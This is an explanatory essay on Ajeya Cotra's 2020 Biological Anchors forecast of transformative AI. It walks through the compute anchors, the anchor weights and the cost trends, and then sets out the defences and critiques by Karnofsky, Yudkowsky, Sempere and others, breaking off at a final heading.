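# How anchor weights and horizon length shaped the Biological Anchors forecast of transformative AI

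## What the 2020 report calculated

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* estimates when artificial intelligence will change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report, usually called Bio Anchors, while she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the dangers of advanced AI, among other things. She released it as a draft in September 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing such a system with the human brain, a human upbringing, the genome and the whole evolution of animals. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median, the year by which she thought the odds were even, was about 2050.

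Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn still called it "the canonical model that many people refer to" in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), an essay about why he would change many of the model's inputs. People have argued ever since about where the date came from, because the calculation mixes measured quantities with numbers that Cotra chose by judgement. Following the arithmetic in order is the easiest way to see which are which.

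### What the forecast was for

Cotra explained the report's purpose in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a believable case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years, so 2036 became a loose target for the new work. If the case held up, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and make more specific bets, since it could guess which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If transformative AI looked implausible for the next 30 years, slower projects such as working with high-school students would become more attractive.

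Although the report ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices, Cotra described its numbers as "very much in flux" when she announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She warned that it might contain errors and asked readers not to share single charts, because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She never finished the report. By the time she spoke to Filan, she was burned out on the project, and some people she respected worried that a polished version would spread on Twitter and draw more investment into AI.

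### The question and its units

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified this as a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy, which would then double every two and a half years rather than every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the AI works, which suits a funder that cares about consequences but makes the cost of building it hard to estimate. So she based the calculation on a more specific case, a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

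The report measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The quantities are so large that only their order of magnitude (factor of ten) matters much. The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP.

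Cotra split the forecast into two questions. The first was how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, a number called the compute requirement. The second was in what year a project could afford the training, given that computation gets cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and budgets grow. The forecast uses that year as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. Cotra told Filan that TAI could come sooner, for instance through a collection of specialised models that nobody would call transformative individually, or later, if suitable training data and environments lagged behind the hardware.

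Long before the report, Ray Kurzweil and like-minded writers had predicted that human-level AI would arrive roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, and their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the cost, because someone who owns such a computer still has to find the right program to run on it. Her report is mainly an attempt to estimate what that search would cost.

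### From the brain to a model

The first input is the computing power of the human brain. Cotra took it from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose report gave a range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The central value is 1e15 because the brain has very roughly 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Neurons might also do complicated things, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total. Cotra considered the brain's computing power the most important parameter in the model because it affects every anchor directly or indirectly.

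Cotra reasoned that a model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still transform the economy, which might reduce the computation it needed by one order of magnitude. But human engineering tends to lag behind evolution. Eyes are smaller than cameras, resolve more and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but take far more resources to manufacture. From comparisons like these, she judged that the engineering penalty would add a couple of orders of magnitude. Together, these judgements raised the neuroscience-based estimate for the brain tenfold, to 1e16 FLOP/s for a transformative model, with a wide spread on either side.

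### The six anchors

Running such a model takes much less compute than training it. Cotra estimated the training compute using six anchors, each a hypothesis that ties the amount required to a biological quantity.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about 1e9 seconds at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e24 FLOP, the figure given by both Cotra in the interview and Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary, starts instead from about 1e27, which presumably already includes a thousandfold penalty for the inefficiency of machine learning. The final median Cotra used in the forecast was higher still, at about 1e28, some ten thousand times the biological figure. She raised it so far because 1e24 FLOP would have been only about ten times the computation used to train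 GPT-3, and existing models always needed much more practice than people do to learn a task.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation that natural selection took to produce the newborn's brain, which Cotra measured from the earliest animals with neurons. Alexander's rounded version of the estimate multiplies 1e16 seconds by 1e20 animals alive at any moment and 1e5 FLOP/s per animal to get 1e41 FLOP. The last factor treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny roundworm, because worms greatly outnumber other animals.

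Three neural-network anchors lie between these and receive most of the weight. They estimate how much data the brain-sized model would need, based on trends that researchers had measured in existing networks. The model would have something like 1e15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, against about 1e11 in GPT-3, and more parameters need more data. The computation needed for each piece of data depends on the effective horizon length, which is how much data, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second, which for a language model is about three or four words. Feedback comes almost at once when predicting the next word, after ten minutes in a game of StarCraft, and after years in an animal's life, when the animal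 has reproduced or failed to.

Nobody knew what horizon length a transformative model would need, so Cotra split one anchor into three. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium one 1,000 to a million, and the long one a million to a billion (about 32 years). Each spreads its probability evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale. Alexander quotes requirements of 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 for the three, and Epoch AI quotes about 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37. These figures are compatible because Alexander's match the bottom of each range and Epoch's match the middle. The three anchors take the model's size from biology and the rest from machine learning, and, as Epoch notes, they do not correspond to any biological process.

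The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing rate but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. GPT-3 had over two hundred times as many. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, and researchers might do the same more efficiently. Because a genome's success can be judged only over a lifetime, this anchor uses a long horizon. The resulting estimate of training compute is about 1e33 FLOP.

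| Anchor | What sets the compute requirement | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing rate, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1,000 to a million subjective seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
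| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after a million to a billion subjective seconds | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals with neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor allows | not specified | 10% |

### The weights

An anchor weight is the probability the forecaster assigns to one anchor. Multiplying each anchor's distribution by its weight and adding the results gives a single distribution for the compute requirement, called a mixture. Cotra's mixture spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

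Summaries of the report disagree about two of the weights in the table. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, while Alexander gives 20% for the short and 15% for the long. Cotra did not state these weights in the interview. But Alexander was listing the values he had to enter in her spreadsheet to reproduce her findings, and Hobbhahn, who adapted her code, lists the same weights as Cotra's 2020 best guess, so Epoch's summary most likely swapped the two numbers. The weights of the three neural-network anchors total 65% either way.

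Cotra called choosing the anchor weights "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because it would require a sharp break from how machine learning had worked so far. She did not believe arguments that a well-ordered curriculum might let a model learn as quickly as a child. She also gave the genome anchor less weight, because researchers did not build models with so few parameters and so much processing, and the nearest attempts had not gone well.

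Cotra also adjusted her probabilities using an economic argument. She thought that if a transformative model had cost a million dollars to train in 2020, somebody would almost certainly have trained one already. At $30 billion, she no longer treated its absence as evidence. Between those two costs, she reduced the probability on a sliding scale. People who expected TAI within about five years objected that this came close to ruling out their view in advance, and Cotra partly agreed: "I sort of am, but not in an absolute sense." She guessed that if she had trusted efficient markets much less and expected sudden progress, her dates would have been earlier by at least five years or so, and perhaps ten.

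The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that none of the anchors is enough. Cotra let it shrink to 3% by 2100 and redistributed the difference among the anchors in proportion to their weights, as a rough allowance for breakthroughs. When she turned off the shrinking during the interview, the probability of TAI by 2100 fell from around 80% to 70%, with little change to the early years. The other 90% depends on her stated belief that some amount of computation in the biological range would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years if they had it today. If a reader gives that belief only a 10% chance, the model's probability of TAI cannot exceed about 10% for any year this century.

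### When somebody could afford it

The report uses three trends to convert the requirement into a date. Unlike the requirement, each trend has a single value for each year, with no range of uncertainty.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. This was a little optimistic, since prices had recently been halving closer to every three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore the older trend. Prices had fallen by about 12 orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years. She guessed that they would fall by half as many over the next 80, so in her model prices level off after dropping another six orders of magnitude.

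Algorithms also improve, so a given result takes less computation each year. Cotra based her estimate of this on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation in 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, or up to 3.5 years for some anchors according to Hobbhahn, reasoning that a narrow benchmark is easier to improve on than a transformative task nobody has yet attempted. She trusted this input least, and Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her note on it: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She told Filan that she had more or less made up the ceilings on algorithmic progress, which differ from anchor to anchor.

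The third trend is spending. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, after several years of very fast growth, and the budget then to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project served as precedents. Some readers found the eventual sum, close to a trillion dollars, absurdly high, and others thought it far less than TAI would be worth. Epoch AI and Alexander both give a doubling time of two years, but in the interview Cotra gave two and a half and said that spending would reach the cap around 2050. If the American economy was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grew at 3% a year, spending would reach the cap in about 2042 with a two-year doubling time and in about 2047 with the slower one, so the slower one fits her date better.

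Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Something that doubles every T years gains 0.30/T orders of magnitude a year, so hardware contributes 0.12, algorithms about 0.12 if the halving time is 2.5 years, and spending 0.15. Together they increase effective compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. Once spending hits its cap, it can grow only as fast as GDP, which adds just over 0.01, and the total drops to about 0.25. Alexander attributes faster growth to the forecast, 3.6 times a year, but the inputs for the years after 2025 give a lower rate. That figure looks closer to the growth rate during the spending surge that Cotra expected before then.

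At 2020 prices, the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP would have cost $3e17. This is in line with *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021), which gives a ballpark of a "million trillion dollars" for training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks. By 2025 a billion dollars should buy 4e26 FLOP, and better algorithms should make this worth about 1.6e27 in 2020 terms, leaving a gap of a little over seven orders of magnitude. Growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until the early 2040s, and 0.25 afterwards, closes the gap in about 2045. This simplified calculation gives a somewhat early date because it uses constant growth rates within each period, while in the actual model hardware and algorithms both improve more slowly as they near their ceilings.

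### The forecast

The same comparison for the whole mixture gives the probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by a given year. Epoch AI puts this at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, but Cotra told Filan that the model's median was 2053, and Karnofsky gives about 2055. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, which Epoch says was to avoid suggesting too much precision.

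Cotra thought the curve gave too much probability to the next few years, when regulation or some other unmodelled obstacle could get in the way, and too little to the period more than 50 years out, by which time researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She trusted the middle of the curve most, although Open Philanthropy's decisions depended more on the early part. With the spreadsheet open during the interview, she gave a probability of about 20% for TAI by 2036, the year that had prompted much of the work. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put her 2020 bottom line at roughly 15%. Both figures are above the 10% that Karnofsky had proposed in 2016.

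## The case that the model makes judgement explicit and sets bounds

Cotra's defenders accepted that she had chosen many of her inputs by judgement. They valued the model because critics could say which inputs they disputed, and because some conclusions seemed to hold across a wide range of values.

### Entering a different view

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who thought Cotra's compute requirements were too high, reviewed the report in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*. He called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to the models that climate scientists use. He likened most other ways of forecasting AI to cruder ways of forecasting temperature, such as extending a graph of past readings, listing things that might push temperatures up or down, or polling people with vaguely related credentials.

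Kokotajlo also said that the model "doesn't actually assume anything", or at most a few very plausible things. Critics often objected that data would hold AI back more than computation would. He replied that they could enter this belief into the model by moving much of the probability towards very large compute requirements and replacing Cotra's trend in algorithmic efficiency with the rate at which they expected data collection to improve. He admitted that the output would be more boring, but said they could still use it. He therefore advised people to start from Cotra's model and adjust it, rather than average her dates with those from other methods.

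Because the framework can express any view, it doesn't favour one, and this flexibility helps only if people can argue more productively about the inputs than about the dates. Kokotajlo's essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* suggests that they can. It asks what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, and how likely the result is to be transformative. A trillion times GPT-3's training computation is 1e35 FLOP, slightly more than the median for the medium-horizon anchor. Answering the question therefore means estimating how much of the probability lies below about 1e35 FLOP, and two people can compare their estimates without discussing anchor weights.

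### Limits on reasonable opinion

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought that many narrow systems would probably spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, with no single decisive training run. Like Cotra, he thought a lack of suitable training data could delay TAI. He added that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could bring it forward by making most of the trial and error in training unnecessary.

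Karnofsky brought up climate models too, but as a contrast. Climate scientists try to estimate every major influence on temperature, so their combined result is a best guess at the temperature. Cotra left out known influences that were almost certain to matter, and he concluded that her model did not give the most likely year. I find this the better of the two comparisons because Cotra's published curve doesn't include a trend for data collection, though a user could add one, as Kokotajlo suggested.

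Karnofsky used the model to set limits on what a reasonable person could believe. He put the probability of TAI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates of 10% to 50% for 2036, 25% to 75% for 2060, and a third to 90% for 2100, but had trouble seeing why anyone would go outside those ranges. On Cotra's projections, somebody could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once, which he described as "swimming in compute". By 2100 a project could match the computation of every animal that ever lived. Researchers would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles by 2060 and 80 years by 2100, and 80 years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed.

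The model gave about 78% for 2100, but he did not take his probabilities straight from it. For 2060, he started from the feeling that he would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived. He would normally translate that into 60% to 65%, but he lowered the figure because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

The upper limit on the probability of transformative AI by 2036 now looks too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by early 2026 the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and anyone whose median falls in the late 2020s puts the probability by 2036 above 50%. Karnofsky had based the limit mostly on his sense that too many uncertain developments would have to happen within 15 years, which the anchors do not measure.

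### From a lifetime to all of evolution

The argument for bounds starts from the human brain, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* calls a "proof of concept". A brain performs about 1e24 FLOP by adulthood. This figure excludes the computation evolution used to find a brain that learns well. Engineers have to find a design as well as train it, so they will probably need more. A lifetime's computation is therefore a plausible lower bound, though a soft one, since an algorithm could in principle learn faster than a child.

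The evolution figure, about 1e41 FLOP, does include the search for a design. Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight and without aiming at intelligence, so researchers who search at least as efficiently should be able to produce something comparable with the same amount of computation.

If both bounds hold, the compute requirement lies between 1e24 and 1e41 FLOP. If affordable computation also passes 1e41 FLOP by 2100, it will have passed the true requirement by then. The anchor weights affect only the estimate of when this happens, so a reader can reject all of Cotra's weights and still accept the conclusion that the requirement will be met by 2100.

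But reaching 1e41 would take a great deal of algorithmic progress. Even after prices level off in Cotra's model, a dollar buys only about 1e23 FLOP. If the American economy grows at 3% a year, 1% of it will be about $2.2 trillion in 2100, enough for 2e35 FLOP. Better algorithms would have to supply the other five or six orders of magnitude. Karnofsky's claim about matching all the animals in history therefore holds only for effective compute, and only if gains measured in training neural networks would also apply to something like a rerun of evolution.

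### Where 1e41 comes from

Nuño Sempere (2022) quotes Cotra's derivation in full in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. To estimate their total computation, Cotra compared very small animals with very large-brained ones. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any time. If there are 1e21 and each performs 1e4 FLOP/s, together they perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, together perform 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much, but for most of the period there were far fewer humans or none. Cotra therefore used the nematodes' 1e25 FLOP/s for the whole period. Alexander's rounded version reaches the same total with a tenth as many animals, each computing ten times as much.

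In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) had already made a similar estimate using insects. They gave each of 1e19 insects the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly and added a factor of ten for other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons. Simulating a neuron takes from about 1 FLOP/s, with most of the detail left out, to about 1e10 FLOP/s. They concluded that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP in total.

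Cotra's figure is near the bottom of that range. But the inputs that Shulman and Bostrom list give a minimum of about 1e34 FLOP/s rather than 1e31, and so a minimum total of 3e41 FLOP. On those inputs, even the least demanding simulation needs slightly more compute than Cotra's supposed upper bound.

Their best argument on the other side is that most of evolution's search was wasted. It selected for resistance to parasites and often favoured animals that matured quickly over animals that learned well, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude but could not tell which. Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because he too considered evolutionary search inefficient.

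### The cost of an environment

Sempere objected that Cotra had counted only the neurons. Training a program to play Go means keeping track of the board as well as running the player, and a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. He did not know how detailed the surroundings would need to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5e11 FLOP/s, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might take far more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

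*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt wrote during a mentorship programme in 2023, tried to quantify this and other objections. Running Minecraft's hardware for the whole of evolution would take about 5e27 FLOP, and running an existing atmospheric simulation would take about 4e29. Both are negligible beside 1e41, although a single copy of Minecraft would represent a planet poorly. At the other extreme, they cite a blogger's proposal to simulate evolution atom by atom, which would take 1e60 FLOP.

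If simulating the environment took as much computation as the brains, Cotra's total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra 1e25 FLOP/s would provide 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre, equivalent to one computer capable of running Minecraft for every 25 square metres. Divided among 1e21 nematodes, it would provide only 1e4 FLOP/s each. The bound therefore holds if a shared landscape is enough, but not if every worm needs detailed surroundings of its own.

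Cotra expected the model to use more computation than its environment, since game-playing AI already used about as much computation as the games did. Shulman and Bostrom argued that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest adequate environment before deciding that the exercise defeated the purpose of the anchor. The anchor was supposed to be based on what evolution did, and estimating the smallest world that might have sufficed requires guessing what else evolution could have done.

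### Knowing where to search

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022) raises a problem that more computation might not solve. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her argument, Lin did not expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality. She was more worried about the search itself. Evolution could reach the human brain by varying genomes, but researchers imitating it would first have to specify a set of architectures for a computer to search, and nobody knows how to specify one that includes anything like a brain. Brains combine forward and feedback connections in complicated ways, follow more complex rules from one moment to the next than artificial networks do, and rewire themselves during life. If researchers define the set too narrowly, it may contain no solution, and if they define it too broadly, 1e41 FLOP may cover only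 a tiny part of it.

A commenter on *A review of the Bio Anchors report* reduced the disagreement to the probability that the brain has some "special sauce" that neither existing algorithms nor an imitation of evolution would find. Lin thought this about 50% likely, Cotra 10%, and the commenter 5% at most. Lin accepted the summary and added that uncertainty about this number might dominate the debate about when transformative AI will arrive, because people who think the probability is high may be "basically unmoved" by Cotra's calculation.

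The exchange supports Kokotajlo's claim that the model can accommodate its critics. Lin's view fits if the user raises the weight on "none of these" from 10% to 50%, and three people could say exactly how much they disagreed. But the change caps the probability of TAI at about 50%, no matter how much computation becomes available, unless somebody finds a new kind of algorithm. The model's biological quantities don't help a reader choose between 50% and 5%.

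### How lucky evolution was

Human existence alone can't show whether evolution produces intelligence on most planets with life or on one in a trillion, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. Ege Erdil (2022), in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, pointed out that if the figure is one in a trillion, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail, and the upper bound might have to be up to a trillion times higher.

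Shulman and Bostrom found that the answer depends partly on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random sample of actual observers, and must look for other evidence, such as abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lines evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are further examples. These cases make it less likely that the steps after that ancestor took extraordinary luck, but the ancestor already had neurons, so they don't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve.

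Erdil discussed two reasons why the correction might be small. The first comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose that intelligence requires several steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, each step takes about the same time on average, and the planet stays habitable for about that long after the last one. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, while apes became humans within a few million, so that change was probably not one of the improbable steps.

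The second reason is that giving one planet more time helps much more than adding planets. If intelligence takes *k* improbable steps, the chance of completing them within a time *T* grows in proportion to *T*^*k*. Erdil estimated from Hanson's model that evolution succeeds on about one planet in 1e20. With ten steps, a planet would need only about 100 times as long to have a good chance, because 100 to the tenth power is 1e20. The bound would then rise from 1e41 to 1e43. With two steps, it would rise to 1e51. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on the number of steps, which nobody has measured, although Philip Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, describes recent research suggesting that the steps were less improbable than people had thought.

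### An estimate from energy

Erdil also estimated evolution's computation from physics, without counting animals. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his calculation. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year, and Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, the annual budget would allow 1e47 erasures. Erdil reduced this by two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is nearer 300 kelvin, two or three because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, four or five because physical systems use far more than the minimum energy, and two or three because most of the energy contributes nothing to evolution. That left about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

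Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. They divided the brain's energy use by its computation to get the energy cost of one FLOP, then repeated the calculation with the energy in a person's food. Most sunlight only warms air, water and rock, so an average joule reaching the Earth should produce less computation than a joule in a person. They therefore expected both methods to give conservative upper bounds.

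| Method | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Energy used by the brain | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |
| Energy used by the whole body | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |

The last two upper bounds are slightly below Cotra's 1e41 and would support her figure as a ceiling, but they are hard to reconcile with the method. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs 1e15 FLOP/s spends 2e-14 joules on each FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would power 2e47 FLOP. Erdil's allowance for energy that contributes nothing to evolution would lower this to no less than 2e44. A total of 6e40 FLOP would use only about 300 years of the Earth's energy budget. The calculation must therefore include some other large reduction, possibly Erdil's correction for inefficiency, which the brain's actual energy use already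 takes into account. The physics supports a ceiling of around 1e45 better than one below 1e41.

Ahuja and Schmidt presented their work as an unpolished draft in their forum summary, and in the full version they questioned whether FLOP was a suitable measure of what evolution did. They noted that, by Cotra's accounting, the ancestral animal population performed about as much computation every second as it took to train GPT-4.

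### The space between the bounds

Raising the evolution figure to 1e45 would hardly change Cotra's median, because that anchor has only 10% of the weight. It would matter more to Karnofsky's confidence about 2100, since better algorithms would then have to make up almost ten orders of magnitude instead of five or six. It would also matter to people such as Sempere, who thought a true rerun of evolution would very probably produce human-level intelligence and had found that a particularly strong reason to take AI this century seriously.

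Even if both bounds hold, they are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Two forecasters could accept a human lifetime and the whole of evolution as limits, yet one might expect a requirement of about 1e32 FLOP and the other 1e37. With the simplified growth rates used earlier for the medium-horizon anchor, the first would expect TAI in about 2037 and the second in about 2055, and the bounds would give neither a reason to change their mind. If the bounds are the only informative part of the model, as Karnofsky's defence implies, then the median of 2052 expresses Cotra's judgement about where the requirement lies between them. Karnofsky relied on the same distinction between bounding and pinpointing when he answered Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the biological comparisons gave no useful information about the date.

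## The case that the guesses had no grounding

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that no choice of weights could fix Cotra's model, because nobody can use the amount of computation in a brain or in evolution to work out how much AI researchers will need. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and is the best-known figure at MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

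### Watts and computation

In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no such graph for knowledge and hardly any idea how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. He thought either gap was enough to make a predicted date unreliable. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly right, nobody could predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum, and combining several bad guesses at that minimum wouldn't help.

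Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, and Yudkowsky objected that the same reasoning should then work for energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The energy comparison looks silly because people know how differently cells and transistors use energy. Yudkowsky expected brains and future AI systems to use computation just as differently, and thought the computation comparison seemed respectable only because people knew less about those differences.

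He was confident that human-level AI could eventually run on less computation than a brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to use billions of cells in parallel to do work that a chip could do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can also imitate a parallel one more easily than the reverse. But this argument is about what is possible and doesn't predict when it will happen.

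He also objected to Cotra's allowance for better algorithms. If the computation needed to get the same result halves every two to three years, he calculated, it should have fallen by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Researchers in 2006 should then have been able to match any system of 2021 by using 50 times as much computation. But they had no good way to use it. Networks with many layers failed to train, and the winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody had a standard way to get better results from a single large model.

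Chess programs support part of this. *Biological Anchors* quotes a discussion in which Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her report, described a comparison of old and new programs. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. The gain on that old task is definite and fairly modest. But nobody can run the comparison forwards, because a 1995 program will not reach the standard of 2015 on any practical amount of computation. Cotra's compute requirement depends on the forward comparison, because it is the amount of computation that the methods of 2020 would take to reach a level nobody had reached.

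Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested a way around the problem. Each algorithm improves with more computation up to a point, and if researchers find a replacement by the time they reach it, the overall relation between computation and performance can stay smooth. Vanessa Kosoy was suspicious of this because she saw no reason for the relation to persist across very different algorithms. Her worry is fair, since Xu's explanation requires the relation to have held through several changes of method.

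Yudkowsky also said that Cotra's date was too late, but he had an imaginary Open Philanthropy object to this. It argues that if training a brain-sized network would work, the estimate is at least a soft upper bound and so carries some information. If it wouldn't work, the true requirement could be higher, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the estimate too high. He admitted "some justice" in this and split his claim in two. He said that the biological method tells a forecaster very little and that, separately, his own view of AI suggested earlier dates.

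For readers who insisted on a biological comparison, he then sketched a rough scale. Researchers in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have needed to rerun evolution, which would take about 1e43 operations. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections, had since reduced the computation needed by some ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should bring it closer to that of a single brain. The two ends of the scale are both anchors that Cotra used. He called the sketch "nothing but a clever argument", but it is the essay's main reason for expecting AI sooner than she did, apart from the general point that researchers look for methods that need less computation.

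### Forecasts that came before

The essay draws much of its force from past forecasts. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs 1e13 operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by 2010, and they did so in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec also forecast human-level AI for about the same time. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 2e16 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. Around 2006, someone online instead estimated that evolution had performed about 1e43 computations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Each new forecaster believed that the last one had merely chosen the wrong biological quantity, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had done the same.

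Moravec's forecast is the clearest failure on this list, but readers who went back to his book disputed that it had failed. They found that he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach the required computing power before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. He also wrote "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. One reader took this to mean machines as intelligent as people. Another thought it meant only the computing power of a personal computer, and found that elsewhere in the book Moravec expected machines to surpass people within 50 years. On either reading, the deadline for AI is later than 2010 and has not yet passed. The remaining record is therefore very little evidence that the method never works.

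Yudkowsky's other historical argument was Platt's law, Charles Platt's generalisation that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits it exactly. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts that the research group AI Impacts had collected. The line implied that a typical forecaster in 2020 would have predicted a date more than 30 years away. When he dropped all forecasts later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the forecasts seemed to fit the law better, and the median was 25 years ahead. *Biological Anchors* puts Cotra at 32 years, using her unrounded 2052, and finds that expected dates have moved later by about a year per year since 1960, but not obviously since 1980.

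Cotra's later estimate also fits poorly with the law that forecasters always put transformative AI thirty years away. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, which was 18 years away. Under the law, it would have been 2052.

### Karnofsky's reply

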